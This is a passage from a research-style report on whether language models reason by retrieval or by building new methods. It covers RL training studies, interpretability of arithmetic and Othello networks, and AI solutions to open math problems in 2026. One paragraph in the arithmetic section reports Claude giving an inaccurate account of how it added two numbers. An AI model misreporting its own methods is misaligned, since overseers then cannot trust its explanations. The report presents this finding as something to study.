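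### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that the model itself produces, so it may only make the model more likely to use methods it already has, or it may build new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better on single attempts, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

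Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

When k is large, a model can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such questions, and 24 of them had at least one sound chain of thought. The AIME check covered only a handful of questions, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

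Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practiced, doesn't give models fundamentally new ways to reason. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, did let a model solve problems that its base version couldn't. The evidence is good for the benchmarks they used, but it doesn't show that the base model retrieves its solutions. A correct line of reasoning that appears once in 200 attempts might be a rarely used template or a lucky assembly of smaller pieces, and pass@k counts both as a success.

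### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly rewarded a model for combining functions. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change strings, each with a meaningless name. They then hid the definitions and ran reinforcement learning on combinations of some of the functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and kept combinations of the others for the test.

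After training on single functions, the model reached about 90% accuracy on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. Training on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the training data included neither depth. This supports the suspicion about OMEGA, where the model was trained on skills only separately.

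The model still combined only 64% of pairs of functions correctly, which is what 80% accuracy per function would give. At that rate it should solve 51% of problems with three functions, but it scored well below that.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. Trained this way on the same pairs, the model never scored above 2.6% on problems with three functions. So the kind of training mattered as well as the practice problems.

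Llama had already been trained on a lot of code, so reinforcement learning may have revived a general habit of working through nested functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ruled this out by training a model from scratch on an invented system for rewriting strings. One rule might shorten ae to c, and another bc to a. They pretrained the model on chains of single steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens.

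The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit. The model needed shortcuts, such as going from bae straight to a, and the pretraining data contained none. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500.

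The base model scored zero partly because of the token limit. It could perform every individual step and might have solved some of these problems with a higher limit. Reinforcement learning combined these steps into a shorter procedure that the base model lacked.

In this report's terms, the shortcuts are new templates. The model found them while working on particular problems, and by the end of training it was mostly reusing shortcuts that had appeared earlier. This is evidence against the view that every template comes from text people wrote, because these templates arose during training and were in no text.

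Abdulsalam and colleagues also explain why imitation did worse. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of these experiments, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes (50%) and 9 of the 12 failures (75%). GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common in the failures. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and teaches the model to copy the step from the two successes that contain it.

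They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved between 4 and 27 of the 40 circuits at each of the four levels that needed shortcuts. The starting model rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, a shortcut it had never needed in training. The replacement is always valid because Y xor Y is always false, and a model that had only memorized particular strings wouldn't have found it.

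### Why both sides can be right

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reproduced both results in one setting. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic stories needing 2 to 10 operations, then ran reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if its steps were correct too.

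On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems it improved pass@128, but only when the practice problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped on problems with 15 to 20.

The way GRPO works helps explain why difficulty matters so much. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a useful mixture is

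1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Reinforcement learning methods that score a model's attempts at a problem against each other learn only when some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the chance of such a mix is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.99 and 0.8% when p is 0.001. Training therefore gets little signal from familiar benchmarks that the model almost always solves, and almost none from problems far beyond its ability.

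The training data also has to contain the right examples. Zhang and colleagues moved the stories to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. At 1% it succeeded, even though the pretraining examples in that setting were all of the simplest kind. In the rewriting experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained one model on just as many shortening steps but with fewer in a row, and it didn't develop the shortcuts reliably.

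Not every result fits this reconciliation. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic with relabeled numbers, either by working forward from the start or backward from the result. Models that knew both methods learned to pick the right one and reached at least 95%. Models that knew only one got no better at the problems that suited the other, and no new method appeared. The runs may have ended too early for one to appear. They lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in the rewriting experiment took thousands of iterations to spread, although the two setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

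Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, disagree more directly. They had models with up to 32 billion parameters write programs from 119 basic operations on grids. The models learned from worked examples to combine operations to a certain depth, which reinforcement learning preserved but didn't increase. The worked examples helped only if they had no shorter solution, and even ten times as many examples with shortcuts didn't help. This agrees well with the letter experiments, where the data let a model ignore half of its instructions.

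*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too. Researchers agree fairly widely that a model learns to combine skills by practicing combinations. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach it deeper combinations than its earlier training did.

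In the Countdown game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned to write expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training. They learned balanced expressions like (8 + 2) × (5 − 1) first, but continued to struggle with ones that nest to the right, like 2 × (9 − (3 + 1)).

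There is much less evidence that models learn new methods. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model learned to combine skills such as simulating gravity and moving boxes, but its score stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. OMEGA found the same for new methods in mathematics. A model trying out familiar steps can happen on a combination that earns a reward, but it may never try an unfamiliar method.

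### From small models to frontier models

The letter experiments gave similar results for models of every size up to 3 billion parameters, and for fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion, which is a useful check on the effect of size. But these models differ from a frontier model mainly in the variety of their training data, because a frontier model has seen functions combined in an enormous number of ways. Variety probably explains the gap between 0.01% and near-perfect scores in the two transformer experiments. The failures of models that trained on three combinations are therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

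Positive results carry over to larger models better than negative ones do, because a single success disproves a claim of impossibility. If a small transformer can build shortcuts that its training text lacked, nothing about transformers or reinforcement learning in general prevents it. But we can't infer from this how often a frontier model builds such shortcuts, or whether it did so on a particular problem.

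*Composition-RL* (2026) gives some direct evidence on size. It joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other, then tested models on chains of three.

| Model size | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With paired problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

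Training on pairs of problems helped models of every size tested, so the effect isn't limited to tiny models. The gains were smaller for the two larger models, which already did better without this training. These chains are simple, though, because the model can solve the problems one after another.

The exact thresholds probably don't transfer to other models or tasks. The 1% in the zoo and school experiment depends on the model, the task and the amount of training. The difficulty limit also moves, because problems that were out of reach become suitable practice as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing new practice problems along the way. A developer who repeats this process many times could take a model much further from its pretraining data than any of these experiments did, and the experiments can't show where the model would stop improving.

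### Training only on text from before a chosen date

An experimenter can also select real text by date. For example, they could train a model only on documents from before 1905, then ask it questions whose answers depend on special relativity, which Einstein published that year. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a related test with models that have not seen the mathematical literature. These tests target a real discovery instead of a puzzle about letters, and the experimenter already knows the answer.

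Text written after the cutoff date is difficult to keep out of the training data. A scan of an old book may have a modern introduction, a library may record the wrong date, and a reprint may include an editor's corrections. Fine-tuning can introduce later knowledge if a modern model writes the example conversations. The test question can also reveal the discovery being tested. For example, asking whether two observers can disagree about which events are simultaneous supplies much of Einstein's idea.

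The letter experiments suggest that small leaks could matter. If 1.5 examples in 10,000 were enough here too, 1.5 million tokens of later physics would be enough in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is about 15 books of 100,000 tokens each. The story experiment suggests a higher threshold, since 0.1% was too little. Neither figure comes from a historical model, so we can't use them to set a safe level of leakage.

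Questions about events after 1905 can reveal some leaks of later text into the training data. A model that can correctly say who won the First World War, for example, was trained on some later text. But a model could fail every such question even if its training data included a misdated physics textbook, so the experimenter would also need to search the data for the discovery itself.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1905 than a modern model trains on, so the model might fail because it is weak in general. A fairer comparison would include problems that physicists had solved by 1904, with the published solutions removed from the training data. If the model could solve those but not the later ones, general weakness would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

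## Looking for retrieval and computation inside the network

The methods described so far use a model's training data or its output to infer how it reached an answer. A researcher who has the model's parameters can also examine the computation directly. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Activations contain whatever the network has computed so far, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

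### Probes, interventions and circuit tracing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one quantity from the activations. For instance, after a network has processed the moves of a board game, a probe might predict from the network's activations whether a certain square is occupied. If the probe works on new games, the activations contain that information.

Even when a probe can read the board position from the network's activations, the network may not use it. A powerful probe might also compute the position itself from activations that record only the moves. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

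An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with an imagined creature that calls out legal moves in a board game and turns out to keep a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board. Finding the grid is like a successful probe. An intervention would swap one seed and check whether the creature's calls change to match.

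Researchers can copy a network's activations on one problem into its run on another (patching), set some activations to zero (knocking out), or add a fixed vector to them (steering).

Circuit tracing follows an answer back through the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a version that replaces part of the network with an approximate copy built from "features", each of which tends to respond to something recognizable, such as Texas. A graph then shows which features strengthened or weakened which others. Because the copy is imperfect, the graph is only a hypothesis, which the researchers test by suppressing features in the original network.

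If a network has built a model of a problem, its activations should represent that particular problem's state and track it correctly as the problem proceeds. Editing the represented state should also change the answer in the way the problem's rules imply. A probe can establish that the activations track the state, but not that editing them would change the answer this way.

### How language models add and subtract

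In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on problems such as 226 − 68. They used patching to find the parts that mattered. In Llama3-8B, those parts alone gave 96% of the full model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the answers.

Most of these neurons (91%) followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Together, such crude rules can still produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 165, another boosts even numbers, and a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 fits all three rules.

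Knocking out the neurons for one type of rule lowered average accuracy from 95% to about 66% on problems where the rule applied, and lowered it less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorized answers or a proper algorithm.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

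When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had solved the addition problem, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace shows nothing like this schoolbook method. They explain that the model learns to describe addition from people's descriptions, but learns to add through a separate process during training. The mismatch shows that a model's account of its own method is poor evidence about that method. Claude wrote this explanation after giving the answer, however, so the mismatch doesn't tell us whether a chain of thought written beforehand would be equally unreliable.

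Other researchers found more systematic methods of arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hands of a clock. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use questions such as "what month is six months after August?" to trace a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B to individual neurons.

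To find the month six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the network places each number on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a different amount. The number 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5 and at 7 on the circle for 10. Groups of neurons add the remainders on each circle separately, and together the results identify the sum.

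The interventions here are unusually convincing. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons of that type in the layer cut it only to 86%. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 and sometimes answered 114, but never a month. They also used this method to locate mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month for a question like "twenty months after October", the copied activations still produced the correct sum, 30 in this case, 63% of the time, so in those cases the error came from turning the sum into a month.

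Feucht and colleagues could change the month by steering the circles only when they enlarged them to ten times their natural size, so other parts of the network probably contribute to the answer too.

### Template, algorithm or neither

The bag of heuristics and the circles may largely describe the same neurons, although they sound like rival theories. A neuron that fires for even sums is a rule of thumb when considered alone, but together with the neurons for the other circles it forms part of a systematic procedure. Nikankin's and Feucht's teams even studied closely related versions of Llama.

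The network still lacks a reliable algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B had enough applicable rules for the problems it got wrong, but they fired too weakly or gave the right answer too little support. The difference from correctly answered problems was slight. An exact algorithm can't fail in this way, and a transformer can learn one. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and verified its whole procedure, including the rare cases.

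In this report's terms, the arithmetic circuits are templates, because the network stored the procedure during training and the two numbers fill its slots. But the procedure is far more general than a stored answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also helped Claude predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

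The circles may also explain why a model that adds well might fail when the base changes. Llama's circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base 10, and the circuit has no way to specify another base. Llama answers most questions about months and weekdays, yet Feucht and colleagues found it surprisingly unable to do explicit arithmetic with remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. The circuit works for months only because a later step converts the ordinary sum into a month. GPT-4 may have added differently, but a circuit like this one would give base-10 answers to base-9 sums unless another part of the network converted them.

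### The board inside an Othello network

Adding two numbers doesn't require much of a problem model, but a board game does, because the player has to keep track of a changing situation. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change color. A record of the game lists only the squares played, so finding the legal moves requires working out each disc's current color.

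In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue records of Othello games, using 20 million games of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have relied on memorized games.

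Their linear probes misread at least 20% of squares, which was little better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer had errors as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for this classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong way to describe what the network represents.

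To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations so that one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On boards that legal play can never reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no game in the training data could have contained those boards. Nanda and colleagues later did about as well with a single addition to the activations at each layer.

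The evidence that the network updates its board from move to move is less clear. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it must compute much of the board in parallel instead of working through the moves one by one. Late in the game, it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the full board appears, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then and a simpler rule is enough. But editing the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the simpler rule doesn't seem to replace the board entirely.

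Nikankin and colleagues cite later work which found that a network of this kind predicts legal moves using many heuristics. This is consistent with the evidence that such a network represents the board, because a collection of small rules can compute the board's state, just as it can compute a sum.

The Othello network builds one half of a problem model, the position in each game, including positions that were not in its training data. It learned the other half, the rules, from 20 million games and cannot revise them during play. In a game with hidden rules, a solver needs to build the rules too, as GPT-6 Astra did in its written notes.

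### Good orbits and the wrong law of gravity

A network can track a state well enough for its own task without having a description that is useful for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be a perfect fit).

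They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. With the true forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system as examples, the network's other predictions were poor.

For a larger test, the researchers trained the model on force data from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

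Part of this failure may be unavoidable. A light planet's orbit around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass, which is part of the formula. The comparison model received the mass directly. But a missing mass can't explain why the formulas get the distance wrong, or why the predicted forces were poor within our solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same.

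Vafa and colleagues compare the network to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who predicted orbits from their elliptical shape before Newton explained them. The comparison seems right, because someone who knows the shape of an orbit can predict the next position without knowing about force, and the original training rewarded only that prediction. The network seems to have learned good templates for orbits, but they were little help with a different question about the same planets.

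They tested Othello networks in a similar way. They gave each possible board a random label, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. When they trained Othello networks to write out the board, the written boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to represent just enough of the board to find legal moves.

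This doesn't overturn Li and colleagues' result, because the two experiments test different things. Li and colleagues changed the board represented in the activations, and the network's predictions of legal moves changed too, so the network was using that representation to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the representation guides what the network learns next, and it mostly doesn't. A person with a good picture of the board could quickly learn to say which player has more discs. By that standard, the network does represent the board, but its representation is a poor problem model.

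### A direction for reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general sign of whether a network is reasoning or remembering. They gave two kinds of questions to models from four families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some questions needed reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and others needed recall, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer, they averaged the activations just before the answer for each kind of question, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a question's position along it is a single number.

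The position along the direction separated the two kinds of questions across six datasets in different subjects and languages. It also tracked finer differences in how much reasoning a question needed. In Llama3-8B, its rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning needed was 0.84. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues then steered the models by pushing activations towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test on many subjects, and they used GPT-4o's ratings to divide its questions into these two types.

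| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% |

So the direction affects the answers, though the gains on school mathematics were small. Hong and colleagues also report that steering raised accuracy from 0% to 21% on 184 questions whose position along the direction didn't match GPT-4o's rating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had picked questions that the model got wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall.

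Hong and colleagues' most relevant experiment compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, a version with new names and numbers. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic, and a slight push raised GSM8K scores a little. The researchers suggest that the models answer some of the original questions from memory. That would fit the results, but the new versions also contain larger numbers, so almost any disturbance might lower scores more on GSM-Symbolic.

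The bigger problem is that the direction may only reflect what a question is about. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested this in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of roughly similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a simple program that used only which words each question contained got 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, and a network could have a direction for that difference without having one for reasoning.

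Nabi also checked whether the direction stays the same after reinforcement learning, as a recent training method assumes. He compared the base model with a public version that someone else had trained on mathematics. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees. It fell to 0.17 in one of the middle layers. But a direction fitted to the trained model still classified 99.5% of the questions correctly.

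A researcher therefore can't find the direction once and assume it works for later versions of a model. But the old direction hasn't vanished, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. Nabi studied one very small model and did no interventions, so his results don't show whether the old direction would still change the trained model's answers.

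Even a perfect version of this direction could detect only the narrowest kind of template, a stored answer. It wouldn't separate stored procedures from new problem models, because working out (5 + 2) × 3 with a stored procedure counts as reasoning here, and so would building a new model of an unfamiliar game.

### Tracing several steps

To find a problem model, researchers need to follow a computation in which one result feeds the next. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a short example, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph of the computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The model therefore used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained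 a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

They also found Claude planning a rhyme in advance. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

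These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the network does. The original graphs also left out the computations that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on, which a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread begins to address.

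A more serious limit is that the traced tasks are short. The Dallas question takes two steps within one pass through the network. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced month questions, which also take two steps, in a model with 8 billion parameters, but didn't work out how the second step happens. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Tracing one pass would show how the model produced one token, but any problem model would be spread over thousands of passes and the text between them.

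## What solved research problems show about new ideas

Nobody can yet trace how a language model computes a long proof, but mathematicians can analyze the finished proof. Open problems are a strong test for retrieval because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had found. The test is incomplete, however, because the model may have used a memorized method that nobody had tried on that problem.

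Even the claim that no stored answer exists needs checking. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that many early AI "solutions" to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were answers the model had found in the literature, or easy consequences of known results. Anyone auditing a proof for novelty has to rule out both possibilities before examining its ideas.

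### The results of 2026

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's guess about how often one distance can repeat among points in a plane. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Fortune (2026) reported. That conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small areas, is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Finding a counterexample is much harder, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely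 to find this one.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In September, it announced its model's proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

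These are successes that someone chose to announce. First Proof, a test organized by mathematicians, fixes its ten research problems in advance and pays experts to grade the answers. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system in the June round solved six or seven of the ten, depending on how strictly one treats small gaps. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The best system was built around the same model, but could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck.

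On the First Proof problems, the AI systems were especially good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new places. In one case, the AI carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue, so the solution took a lot of work but no new idea.

### OpenAI's October release

The largest sample of AI mathematics came out on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Quanta Magazine counts 377 results). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had some success with 9.3% of them. The table gives their breakdown of the results, and a result can appear in more than one row.

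| Kind of result | Share of the 372 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | 63% | about 234 |
| Special cases solved | 27% | about 100 |
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |
| Complete proof checked by computer in the Lean language | 42% | about 156 |

Full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems attempted. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

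The success rate is weak evidence of how the model works, because it depends so heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten August results, which would be a rate of 2%. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. People fail at most open problems too, so a low rate isn't a sign of retrieval. Comparing the 372 problems with the roughly 3,600 on which the model made no progress would be more informative, because it could show whether the failures mostly needed a new concept.

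According to the release, the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which limits how much searching the model can have done. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, enough for 50 to 1,000 approaches if each takes 20,000 tokens. A typical result therefore didn't require 10,000 agents, but the model could still have tried far more approaches than a person would have patience for. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't count the failed attempts behind the others.

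In one of the theorems, the model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers. They could have extended that result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but after decades nobody had found one. The model's proof does not use such a formula, whereas a solver that could only fill in the best-known template would have been stuck without one. The proof also relies on two other new results in the release, so the model was not simply combining published theorems.

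### Points one unit apart

In the unit distance problem, the best-known way to get many equal distances is a square grid. Because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 others at a distance of 5. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances all become 1. Other whole numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and they give better grids. According to Physics World, Erdős thought that n points could never have more than about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1, where C is a constant. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more.

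OpenAI attributes the improvement to algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. The grid is already connected to this subject, because the point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, and the number of ways to write 25 as a sum of two squares depends on how 25 factors among such numbers. The model used number systems of higher degree.

The commentator vzocca writes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the proof is older than the result, and that the model's only original contribution was to combine them at a degree nobody had tried. But the number theorist Arul Shankar said in OpenAI's announcement that the proof shows models having "original ingenious ideas". The two agree about the proof if choosing the combination counts as an idea.

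That choice is hard to explain as the use of a narrow template, since nobody had solved a problem of this type in this way. A general template could explain it better. Number theorists routinely take an argument about numbers of the form a + bi and ask whether it works in a larger number system. A model that had learned to do this and tried it on hundreds of open problems might well have found one where it worked.

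### Half a geometric series

A smaller result from around the same time can be audited more precisely, because the person whose proof the model extended examined the new proof. Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions by the mathematician Mel Nathanson about sets of k whole numbers. If you add h members of such a set in every possible way, with repeats allowed, how many different totals can you get? And how large must the numbers be for such sets to produce every possible count?

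For sums of two numbers, Nathanson's answer used numbers up to 2^k − 1. In 17 minutes, ChatGPT replaced this with a bound that grows only as the square of k. Gowers explains that Nathanson's construction in effect combines powers of 2, whose pairwise sums are all different, with some evenly spaced numbers. Mathematicians know much more compact sets with the same property. The first 20 powers of 2 run past 500,000, while the most compact set of 20 numbers fits below 300. ChatGPT replaced one known component with another that works better, which is close to filling a slot in a template. But the replacement is obvious only after someone has redescribed Nathanson's argument in these terms, and Gowers can't tell whether ChatGPT did that.

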